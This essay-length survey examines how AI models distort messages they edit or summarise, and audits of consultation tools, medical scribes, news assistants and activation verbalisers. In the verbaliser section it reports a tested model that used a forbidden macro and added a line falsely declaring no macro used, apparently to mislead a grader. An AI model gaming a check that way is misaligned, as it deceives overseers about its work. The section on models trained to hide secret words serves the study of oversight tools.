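Having a different model read the argument would remove the effect of habits peculiar to one model, but not mistakes that models share. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's description of a product, research paper or film and a model's description of the same thing. The five models had also written descriptions, so Żatuchin could check whether they favoured their own. After adjusting for how appealing each writer's text was and how lenient each judge was, they chose their own text an average of 1.9 percentage points more often than other models' text, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

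They did, however, share a strong preference for AI writing, so replacing one AI judge with another would not have corrected it. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them only 36% of the time. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports a similar pattern for summaries, where models preferred generated summaries to human ones even when a different, smaller model had written them.

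It is less clear whether models also favour their own work in particular. A model that picks its own wrong answer may be biased, or it may just be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated these explanations by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Only about half of the earlier findings they rechecked remained statistically significant. On one set of open-ended questions, however, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own inferior answers by 23 percentage points more than other models' inferior answers. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries more generously than other judges did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own more harshly.

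These experiments measured which text a model prefers or rates highly, not what it takes the text to mean, so they are only indirect evidence about round-trip tests. A direct test would pair every writing model with every reading model and have people read a sample of the arguments. Żatuchin's calculations suggest that testers should add models before repetitions. A test with eight models and 200 trials per pairing would detect a five-point preference among models for their own text about as reliably as a test with five models and 3,000 trials per pairing.

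### Edits to essays that people wrote themselves

Liu's experiment used positions that nobody held. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) instead used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each essay, and the student had then revised it. The researchers gave three AI models the same drafts and comments and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

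The students' revisions changed the meaning a little, in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. These results come from comparing embeddings, which also reflect style, so a large shift does not prove that the argument changed.

In one case, though, the meaning clearly changed. A student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and that America was not ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed, and it dropped "perhaps".

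Abdulhai's team also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Those who had GPT-4o-mini write much of the essay took a neutral position 68.9% more often than those who had no AI. This seems to conflict with Liu's finding that models exaggerate. The difference may be because Liu's models were told which side to take, while a person who asks for an essay on money and happiness may not mention a side. But participants chose how much to use the AI, and those with no firm opinion may have relied on it more. The result also depends on the judgment of another AI model, GPT-4o, which classified the side each essay took.

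### Messages that pass through several models

Small distortions can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input. Suppose an argument about some proposition goes through GPT-5.4's round trip twice, and the second writer starts from the position that the first reader chose. If the rates for this proposition equal GPT-5.4's averages, the chance that "agree" comes out as "agree strongly" is

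(0.777 × 0.996) + (0.147 × 0.777) ≈ 0.89.

The chance that it is still "agree" is only about 2%. Once a message has become "agree strongly", it nearly always stays there.

Researchers call an end point like this an attractor. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), models repeatedly retold texts from other models, and the researchers tracked how positive, toxic, difficult and long the texts became. They found that biases too small to notice in one retelling could build up and pull the texts towards attractors. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) passed texts through chains of translations, for example between English and Thai, and found that longer chains usually distorted the texts more. Less random output and stricter instructions reduced the distortion. Both studies used models that are now old. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) notes that most such research relied on translations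 or social content instead of facts that a program could check.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models documents from 52 fields of work and asked for edits in pairs, with the second undoing the first. In one task, a model had to split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. Each edit took place in a new session, and each document went through ten of these round trips. A program written for that kind of document then compared the result with the original. The program for recipes, for example, penalises changing 200 g of butter to 800 g but accepts 0.2 kg.

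| Model | Score after one round trip | Score after ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 48.3% |

Kimi K2.5 and GPT 5 looked equally reliable after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can miss large differences. The results also depended heavily on the kind of document. Of the 19 models, 17 handled Python code with almost no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 11 of the 52 fields.

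A model that returned every document unchanged would score 100%. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT 5.4, itself one of the 19 models, check whether models had attempted the edits in 12,409 steps. It judged that they had attempted at least part of the edit in 93.8% of steps, but only part of it in about one in six. A partial edit is easier to undo. The researchers also assume that a second edit will rarely happen to correct an error in the first. This is reasonable for random slips in a set of accounts, but less so for a misunderstanding that a model repeats in both directions.

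This method works only for edits that can be undone. Nobody can rebuild an article from its summary, because a summary is supposed to leave things out.

### Summaries that move an article's politics

Researchers can compare a summary with its source on a single feature, such as political position. In *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) had several models summarise 20,344 news articles on five disputed issues in US politics. The summaries leaned towards the Democrats, most strongly on gun control and healthcare, with differences of up to 9.5% and 6.1% on the researchers' measure. Newer models may behave differently.

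*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) studied nine more recent models and found that summaries tended to move towards the political centre. The two results may be compatible. A summariser that moves everything towards the centre makes right-leaning articles look more left-wing and left-leaning articles look more right-wing, so the average shift depends on which articles the researchers chose. A transition matrix with left, centre and right as its rows would show whether a model's summaries shift towards one side or towards the centre.

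The judge is a problem here too. Kennedy and colleagues used one fixed AI judge to score all the summaries, and they found that models tended to place the original articles too close to the centre. If their judge did the same, some of the apparent shift would have come from the scoring.

A summary can also be slanted without favouring a party. Framing means influencing how readers see an event by choosing what to emphasise and omit. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured framing in news summaries by 27 models and found that these often contained more of it than summaries written by people, especially on science and public health. They calibrated their AI judges against 320 expert-labelled examples, which makes the result more trustworthy than an unchecked AI score.

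### Changing one detail that should not matter

A tester can often name a feature of the source that should not affect the summary, even when there is no agreed ideal summary. In a swap test, the tester changes only that feature, such as the person's sex, and compares the summaries of the two versions.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with social workers' descriptions of older people's needs, taken from the records of a London local authority. Llama 3 made a copy of each record with the sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith". Rickman removed records in which sex did matter, such as those mentioning a mastectomy, and pairs whose sentences no longer matched in length. That left 617 pairs, which four models summarised at six different length limits. These are the numbers of health-related words in the summaries by the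 two newer models:

| Type of word | Gemma, woman | Gemma, man | Llama 3, woman | Llama 3, man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |

Gemma used 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words when the record described a man. Llama 3 showed no significant difference. Some pairs of Gemma's summaries differed more than these totals show. In one summary, a man went to hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. When the same record described a woman, Gemma wrote that the fall led to "subsequent health complications". Gemma described men as disabled 18 times and women once.

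Differences like these could arise because the model invented illnesses for men or because it left out women's. Rickman checked for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where the model had invented one, out of about 1.6 million possible cases, so omission must explain most of the gap.

Rickman's test of the health-word totals has the same weakness as the t-test in the blood-flow study, because it treats words from the same record as independent. A permutation test that randomly exchanged "man" and "woman" within pairs would avoid the problem. But Rickman also analysed the summaries' emotional tone with a method that accounted for which record each summary came from, and found that Gemma's summaries were more negative about men. The comparison between Gemma and Llama 3 is less secure, because Llama 3 had tidied up and rewritten every record before either model summarised it, which might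 have made Llama 3's own summaries more consistent within pairs.

The study used models from 2024 and records of 200 to 500 words, and it did not measure whether anyone received less care. Rickman worries that care managers rely partly on such notes to decide how urgently to act.

Passing a swap test does not make a summary accurate. A model that left out everyone's falls would treat men and women equally and still be dangerous. The test also needs a feature that can be changed on its own. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) compared summaries of life stories told by people of different races and genders. The summaries emphasised work for Black women and leisure for white women, and described events more positively than the people themselves had. Because these people had lived different lives, the study could not show what a model would have written if a white woman had told a Black woman's story.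 Changing the speaker's race in the transcript would not settle this either, because race may have shaped the events she describes.

### Putting the same questions to both texts

A tester can also look for errors by asking the same questions of the source and the summary. In the method from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), a program writes questions about the summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and compares the answers. If the summary lists a broken hip for Mr Smith and the record lists a broken neck, the question "What did he break?" gets two different answers, which reveals the error.

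This check misses omissions because the questions come from the summary. A summary that repeats one true sentence and leaves out everything else gets full marks. Most of Gemma's vaguer summaries of women's records would too. For example, "subsequent health complications" is true, but a question about that phrase might not mention delirium.

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a summary using questions about both the source and the summary. A language model writes six to twelve questions about the source, and the coverage score is the share that the summary can answer. The model also writes four to ten questions about the summary and compares the answers with the source to give a consistency score. Both scores are needed because a question counts as covered even if the summary answers it wrongly. On long documents, the scores ranked summaries much as people did, with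 correlations of up to 0.74 for coverage and 0.68 for consistency.

Twelve questions cannot cover a long document. If a report makes 60 points and each is equally likely to come up, the questions have a one-in-five chance of catching any particular omission. In practice, the model writes questions about the points it rates as most important. If the same model writes both the summary and the questions, it may leave a point out of both because it rates that point as minor.

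Nguyen and colleagues also fed the unanswered questions and wrong answers back to the summariser, which raised coverage scores by up to 84% for initially poor summaries. The same kind of check both guided the revisions and scored them, so this does not show that the summaries improved equally on points the questions did not cover.

The wording of the questions also matters. In the tenant's case, her message and the letter that turned "might" into "will" both give the answer "June" to "When is she moving out?", but they give different answers to "Has she decided to move out?" A program that looks for names, dates and numbers may never generate the second question, so the sender should write a few questions herself before she sees the draft.

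## Audits of AI summarisers in use

An AI system may sort people's answers to a government consultation or write up visits in which patients describe their symptoms to a doctor. These people rarely get the chance to write test questions first, and they may never see the result. Auditors can still compare the output with what people wrote or said. They have less control than in a laboratory test, but they can study real messages and the people who rely on the summaries.

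### Sorting answers to a public consultation

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI (i.AI) built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes, which officials edit. A language model then assigns themes from the list to each answer. Horton (2025) reports in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days* that the tool took about two hours to group the answers from a review of the water industry, which drew more than 50,000 responses.

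i.AI's own staff evaluated the tool on a live Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, which Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) describe in *Consult Evaluation*. The principals were the 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations that responded, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Six reviewers working for the Scottish Government judged whether Consult had chosen the right themes. They were not blind, because each reviewer saw an answer beside the themes Consult had ticked and changed any ticks that seemed wrong.

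The reviewers left the themes unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy, was 0.76:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted, and recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found. If an answer contains two themes and Consult finds only one, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

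In an earlier evaluation, two people who reviewed the same responses agreed with an F1 score of 0.81 and chose exactly the same themes 62% of the time. Makinson and colleagues conclude that Consult differs from a person about as much as people differ from one another. But the Scottish test made agreement easy, since a reviewer in a hurry could agree with Consult by doing nothing. The human figures also come from a different consultation. A fairer test would have two people code the same answers without seeing Consult's ticks, and then compare all three sets of themes.

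### Why unexpected views are most at risk

Consult could label an answer "Other" if the person gave a reason that was not on the list, or "No Reason Given" if they gave none. It used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded no reason where the reviewer saw one.

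Some of these cases arose because the reviewers overlooked a suitable theme or used "Other" for negative answers in general. They later realised that most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced and then shortened.

Consult also missed rarer themes more often than common ones, even when the rarer themes were on the list. Makinson and colleagues published full counts for one of the six questions. On that question, Consult missed 17% of the mentions that reviewers recorded for the three most common themes and 31% for the other seven, including five of the ten mentions of the rarest theme.

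An average score hides such losses. If 1% of respondents make a point that nobody expected and Consult misses it every time, the F1 score falls by at most 0.01. The evaluation puts more weight on how themes rank, and found that they moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question. Rankings are even less sensitive to rare views. The evaluation also describes the top three themes as unchanged, but on the question with full counts, Consult and the reviewers put the same three themes in a different order and disagreed about which was the most common.

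Human analysts may also miss rare views, because they often draw up their themes from a sample of responses. Consult uses all the responses, which the Scottish reviewers thought reduced bias. But Consult rarely flagged unexpected arguments, as a person can while coding. A consultation is not a vote, so one respondent who notices that a rule would accidentally ban a useful treatment may deserve more attention than 300 who repeat a familiar argument.

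The reviewers took a median of 23 seconds per response. At that rate, checking 50,000 responses would take about 320 hours, so they understandably hoped to check only a sample in future. A sample should include extra responses labelled "No Reason Given", because unexpected views are likely to get that label.

### Errors in notes of medical visits

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts a note for the doctor to correct and approve. The patient and the doctor are both principals, because the note has to convey what each of them said.

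In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of the drafts. Taylor (2026) reports in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* that 18% of the assessed drafts left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained invented information, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation, for example by attributing it to the wrong person. Doctors judged that 5.3% of drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

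Some of these errors changed the meaning of a real statement. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Another turned an instruction to continue a medicine under certain conditions into "take for one month". A third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue.

The doctors who had conducted the visits judged the drafts, so they knew that AI had written them. They usually assessed a draft about four hours after the visit. The study had no human-written notes for comparison.

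The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had tested 20 AI scribes it approved for health-care providers. Each vendor received recordings of the same two simulated visits, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. Nine systems fabricated information, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one visit.

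These figures count systems that made an error, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong. The evaluators knew they were judging AI and had no human notes for comparison. The vendors produced the notes out of the evaluators' sight and could have submitted the best of several attempts at each recording, so their scribes may do worse in a clinic.

### Comparing scribes with people

Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Clinical Notes*, compared notes by Suki, an AI scribe their group had helped to develop, with notes by medical specialists. Both sets of notes were based on the same recordings and transcripts of 97 real visits. Two clinicians assessed each pair of notes without knowing which was which. They reported invented content in 31% of assessments of the AI notes and 20% of assessments of the human ones. Without the human baseline,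 a reader might have attributed the whole 31% to AI.

That 31% is nearly three times the rate in the Davis pilot. Palm's judges could check the recording, while the Davis doctors had been in the room but assessed the notes afterwards. Doctors may therefore overlook many inventions in their own notes, although the two studies also used different forms and possibly different scribes.

Other comparisons with people have produced very different results. UW Medicine describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Thirty blinded raters scored the notes, and the human notes did better in every case. By contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of a scribe in an outpatient service, compared 18 pairs of notes from the same appointments and found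 the AI notes slightly better overall. These are the average quality scores as a percentage of the maximum, with the veterans' figures, from HealthDay, covering only the visit with the largest gap:

| Study | Who wrote the human notes | Human notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palm | Specialists using recordings | 85% | 84% |
| Veterans, back pain visit | Clinicians using recordings | 88% | 41% |
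| Outpatient trial | Clinicians in their usual practice | 87% | 93% |

Recording quality may explain part of the difference. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the veterans' visits involved accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. Palm's team excluded recordings too poor to transcribe properly.

The choice of human baseline also matters. A clinic deciding whether to buy a scribe needs to compare the scribe's notes with those its own doctors write on a normal working day, as the outpatient trial did. A specialist recruited to write notes for a study may take more care, but was not in the room with the patient. Palm and colleagues think the treating doctor, without time pressure, could write a considerably better note than either of the two they compared.

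Some clinics employ human scribes. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, cites a comparison of AI and human scribes in 710 emergency visits. The AI notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adult patients, but worse for children.

An overall quality score can also hide a dangerous error, because a note that names the wrong drug could still get a good total if it is clear and complete. In the outpatient trial, the AI notes scored higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy.

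### What a recording leaves out

All of these judges compared a note with what someone had said, or with their memory of it, so they would miss anything the patient conveyed without words. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on 100 simulated medication histories. The scribe got 98% of the details right with video but only 81% with audio alone, and omissions rose from 10 to 358. The strength and form of a medicine were especially hard to get from sound. An auditor who had only the transcript would have missed the same details, and might have rated the audio-only notes as almost entirely accurate.

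People also correct themselves during a conversation. A patient may say she takes a tablet every morning and then remember that she stopped last week. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* warns that an AI scribe may keep the first statement despite the correction. An auditor can catch this mistake by reading the whole transcript, but the transcript won't include a correction the patient thinks of only after the visit.

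The patient could supply some of this missing information, but neither the Davis pilot nor Palm's study asked patients to check the notes, and the patients in the Ontario tests were simulated. It is unclear how often patients read AI-drafted notes, or how many mistakes they would find. A clinic could test this by asking some patients to read the account of their symptoms and medicines before they leave. Patients would probably notice a spouse's medication in their own record, but might not recognise a wrong dose in the treatment plan.

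Patients could miss omissions, as doctors do. An expert quoted by The Hospitalist considers omissions harder to spot than fabrications because the rest of the note still reads coherently. Before showing patients the note, it may help to ask them what they most wanted the doctor to know.

### AI assistants that relay the news

When an AI assistant answers a question about the news, the principals are the journalists whose reports it uses and the people those journalists quote. One of the largest audits of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In total, 271 journalists assessed 2,709 answers in 14 languages.

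They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common kind, found in 31% of answers, was poor sourcing, such as a missing link or a link to a page that did not support the claim. A missing link makes an answer harder to check but does not misrepresent what the journalist meant. Significant inaccuracies, which are better evidence of distortion, affected 20% of answers.

Quotations provide the clearest evidence because the original words are on record. Of the 1,053 answers that included a direct quote, 12% had significant problems with it. Perplexity, for example, quoted a union leader as complaining about "drastic pay reductions" when the leader's words were "savage pay cuts". It also included a quote, without naming the speaker, saying that the criteria for Turkey's EU membership "remain unmet". The European Parliament had said that the criteria were not up for negotiation.

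The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, which makes the comparison between assistants fairer. But they knew that all the answers came from AI, so any general bias against AI could still have affected their judgements. They also worked for organisations that compete with these assistants for audiences. However, project teams checked that there was clear evidence for every significant problem, and the journalists were well placed to notice when an answer misrepresented their own broadcaster's reports.

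The audit had no human baseline, and the EBU acknowledges that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this kind. The auditors could have asked journalists to answer some of the same questions under a short deadline and mixed their answers with the AI ones. That would have shown how much of the 45% reflects strict marking or hard questions.

### Audits of products that keep changing

The BBC ran a similar audit six months earlier. Between the two audits, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems fell from 51% to 37%, a larger drop than chance would easily explain. The assistants may well have improved, but the second audit also used fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. It also used only free versions, whereas the first used paid versions of some products.

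Audits of AI summarisers can be out of date by the time they are published. When the EBU published its results in October 2025, the default model in the free version of ChatGPT had already changed. The EBU said then that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it does not appear to have published another international round. Medical audits have the same problem. When Palm and colleagues published their study in 2025, they described their notes, from October 2024, as outdated.

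In August 2026, NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard tested six chatbots and four search engines with 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026) reports in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. This is encouraging, but the test did not measure whether assistants quote true stories accurately.

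Auditors can measure change more reliably by running the same questions or recordings on each new version. They also need some new material each time, in case developers have trained a model on the old test. The right answers to old news questions may have changed too.

### Which errors people act on

The Ontario audit found that scribes sometimes recorded the wrong drug, which a laboratory test can also show, and that the province had approved these scribes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of a vendor's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. OntarioMD, which helped assess the scribes, issued guidelines to doctors on reviewing the notes, but doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had done so.

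Audits can also show how much checking people do. In the Davis pilot, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts untouched. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so this light editing is not alarming in itself. But individual doctors changed from 2% to 69% of the words on average, so how well a patient is protected from errors may depend on which doctor she sees.

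Taylor does not report whether the serious errors survived into the final notes. Hospitals could find out by comparing the recording, the draft and the final note. They could then check whether an error changed a patient's treatment. Such a study would need many visits, since few drafts contain a serious error and doctors probably correct most of those.

News readers have less reason than doctors to check a summary against its source. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, so most people who read an altered quote will probably never see the original. They may also blame the news source for the AI's mistakes. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors.

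## Planted-knowledge tests of AI models that describe other models

A reader who distrusts an AI news summary can open the original article. When the principal is an AI model, the original is a set of activations, which nobody can read directly. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a list of activations for each word or word fragment. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, each list contains 3,584 numbers.

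Overseers want verbalisers to put these lists into words because a model's visible output may leave out something that affects its behaviour. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from tests of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, but it used one anyway and then added a line to its script that read "No_macro_used=True". A verbaliser described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's own text never mentioned a grader.

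If that description is accurate, it exposes an attempt to cheat. But another language model could have produced the same description from the script alone. Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. To justify this claim, researchers must show that the words depend on the target model's activations and not only on the verbaliser's existing knowledge.

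### How a verbaliser receives activations

Researchers run the target model on some text and copy its activations from one layer. They then give the verbaliser a prompt containing a placeholder and a question, such as "What is the secret word?" As the verbaliser processes the placeholder, the researchers insert the copied activations, and the verbaliser answers as though they had come from an ordinary word in its prompt.

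Methods differ in how much they copy and how they insert it. Patchscopes copies the activations for a single word and usually needs no further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) copies them for the whole text and trains the verbaliser on questions with known answers. A later design, the Activation Oracle, adds the copied list v to the verbaliser's own list h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list, treated as an arrow in space. The software therefore takes a direction from the target and scales it to match the length of the verbaliser's own activations.

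The verbaliser is usually a copy of the target, because two copies represent information in much the same way. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) passed activations from one company's model to another's, and LIT's average accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.08.

But a verbaliser that is a copy of the target also starts with almost everything the target has learned, like a facilitator who has attended all of the speller's classes. Once the verbaliser can tell from the activations that a text is about the United States, it can answer "dollar" to a question about currency, even if the target computed nothing about money.

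### Answering without the activations

Li and colleagues first checked whether popular tests of verbalisers required activations at all. The tests asked for facts such as a country's currency, an athlete's sport or the company behind a product. The researchers gave some models the target's activations and others only the text that the target had read. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact, for versions of Llama and Ministral with eight billion parameters:

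| What the answering model received | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one word (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Activations for the whole text (LIT) | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The text, with no activations | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The verbalisers must have learned which country or athlete the question was about from the activations, because they never saw the text. But the last row shows that the subject's name was enough. These tests are like asking a speller questions that the facilitator can answer, so a high score does not show whose knowledge produced it.

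The researchers also trained a separate model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the reconstruction. Its average accuracy was again 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore answer by recovering the text and then using its own knowledge. The scoring may have understated how well this works, because only the first 20 tokens (words or word fragments) of an answer counted and models that answered from text tended to be wordier.

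### Facts about invented people

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li's team invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained a target model on made-up biographies and interviews until it had learned these facts. The verbaliser had not seen these facts, just as a blinded facilitator has not seen the picture shown to the speller.

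In one version, each person's details fitted the stereotypes associated with their name. LIT named the right country 72% of the time, though a name is a strong clue to the country. A model that received only the text got 36%, but its longer answers put it at a disadvantage. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people and trained a new target on them, LIT's accuracy for countries fell to 3%.

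The shuffled version resembles the trials in which the speller and the facilitator saw different pictures. The target had learned one set of facts, while the names suggested another. The verbaliser's answers matched the original, stereotyped details better than the shuffled details the target had learned. This does not quite prove that the verbaliser supplied the stereotypes, because the target had presumably also picked them up in its original training and might have passed them on.

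The last version removes that ambiguity because even the countries and foods were fictional. Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on every kind of question. Li and colleagues then trained verbalisers on fictional facts of this kind and repeated the test with targets that did or did not know them. These are averages over the six kinds of question:

| Who had learned the fictional facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
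|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

A verbaliser that reported only information in the target would score zero in the last row, but Patchscopes scored 0.50 on board games. Both methods scored about the same whether the target contained all of the information or none of it.

The scores in the last two rows include some lucky guesses, because the verbaliser had learned at most ten possible answers to each question and Patchscopes was marked correct if any of its many outputs contained the answer. Even a lucky guess had to come from a list that only the verbaliser had learned.

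The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. According to a later paper by other researchers, the target's prompt said only "My name is", followed by the person's name. Completing that prompt doesn't require the person's favourite board game, so a target that had learned it may not have computed it. When Li's team trained a simple classifier directly on the activations of a target that had learned the facts, the classifier got only about 25% right. The verbalisers may therefore have had only a weak signal. That wouldn't justify their answers in the last row, where they had no signal about these facts.

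The study tested only eight-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards, and mostly used questions with short answers. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on some other tasks, but larger or better-trained verbalisers might behave differently.

### Activation Oracles and secret words

The later paper, *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), responded to an earlier version of Li's work. Its verbalisers learned from about a million examples to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, classify texts, and predict the words before or after the ones whose activations they received.

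The researchers then tested the oracles on 20 targets, each trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The activations came from prompts that did not contain the word. The oracle had never trained on these targets, so it could not have learned in training which word belonged to which target. It named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. Even random guessing from the list of 20 words would be right only 5% of the time.

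Karvonen's team also made its own version of the test, using shuffled facts about invented people. Oracles for three open models got about 14% right, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. An untrained verbaliser for the open models got about 5%. A better baseline would be the same oracle reading a target that had never learned the biographies, because an oracle that always answered "pizza" would sometimes be right about a person's favourite food.

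These results show that a verbaliser can report facts it did not already know. They are consistent with Li's zeros, which came from tests where the verbaliser had to produce the names of fictional foods and countries without ever having seen those names. The oracles also missed most of what the targets knew about these people, since the targets answered more than 80% of open questions about them when asked directly.

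### Confidence and blind spots

An oracle that is right a fifth of the time would be much more useful if users could tell which of its answers to trust. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring confidence on four oracles, which named the secret word in 17% to 65% of samples.

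Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. In two samples from a target that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle gave 100% for both a right answer and a wrong one. Asking the same question 20 times and measuring how often the most common answer appeared worked much better, giving 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one. If the auditor had a list of possible words, having the oracle score each one worked better still. This also made the answers more accurate, and more than doubled the share that one oracle got right.

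However, checking whether repeated answers agree would not reveal that a verbaliser is drawing on its own knowledge. A verbaliser that associates a name with Italy might answer "pizza" 20 times out of 20. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the oracle's own knowledge does not particularly favour the hidden word.

It might seem sensible to train an oracle on the same model it will inspect. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that this can make it worse. They trained some oracles on the original model and others on versions that were hiding a word. For targets that gave hints freely, these are the shares of hidden words that each oracle named:

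| What the oracle had trained on | Hidden words named |
|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The secret word was still detectable inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the problem arose when the oracle turned the activations into an answer. The oracle probably learned to ignore the secret because it was present in the activations throughout training, whatever the right answer was. The effect was smaller with targets trained to refuse questions about their secret, but every oracle did worse on those targets. If an auditor trains an oracle on a suspect model and the oracle reports no secret, the model may still have one.

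### Rebuilding an activation from its description

Activation Oracles are trained on questions whose answers researchers already know, but nobody has a list of correct answers about what an ordinary activation contains. A natural language autoencoder uses two models so that it can be trained without such a list. The verbaliser describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. During training, the verbaliser gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original.

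If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average activation, the reconstruction score is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where E means the average over many activations. Always returning the average activation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This is a round-trip test, like turning an opinion into an argument and back, except that the message is a list of numbers. The score compares only numbers, so the English in the middle doesn't have to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start by training the verbaliser on text summaries written by Claude. In early experiments without this step, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction score rose.

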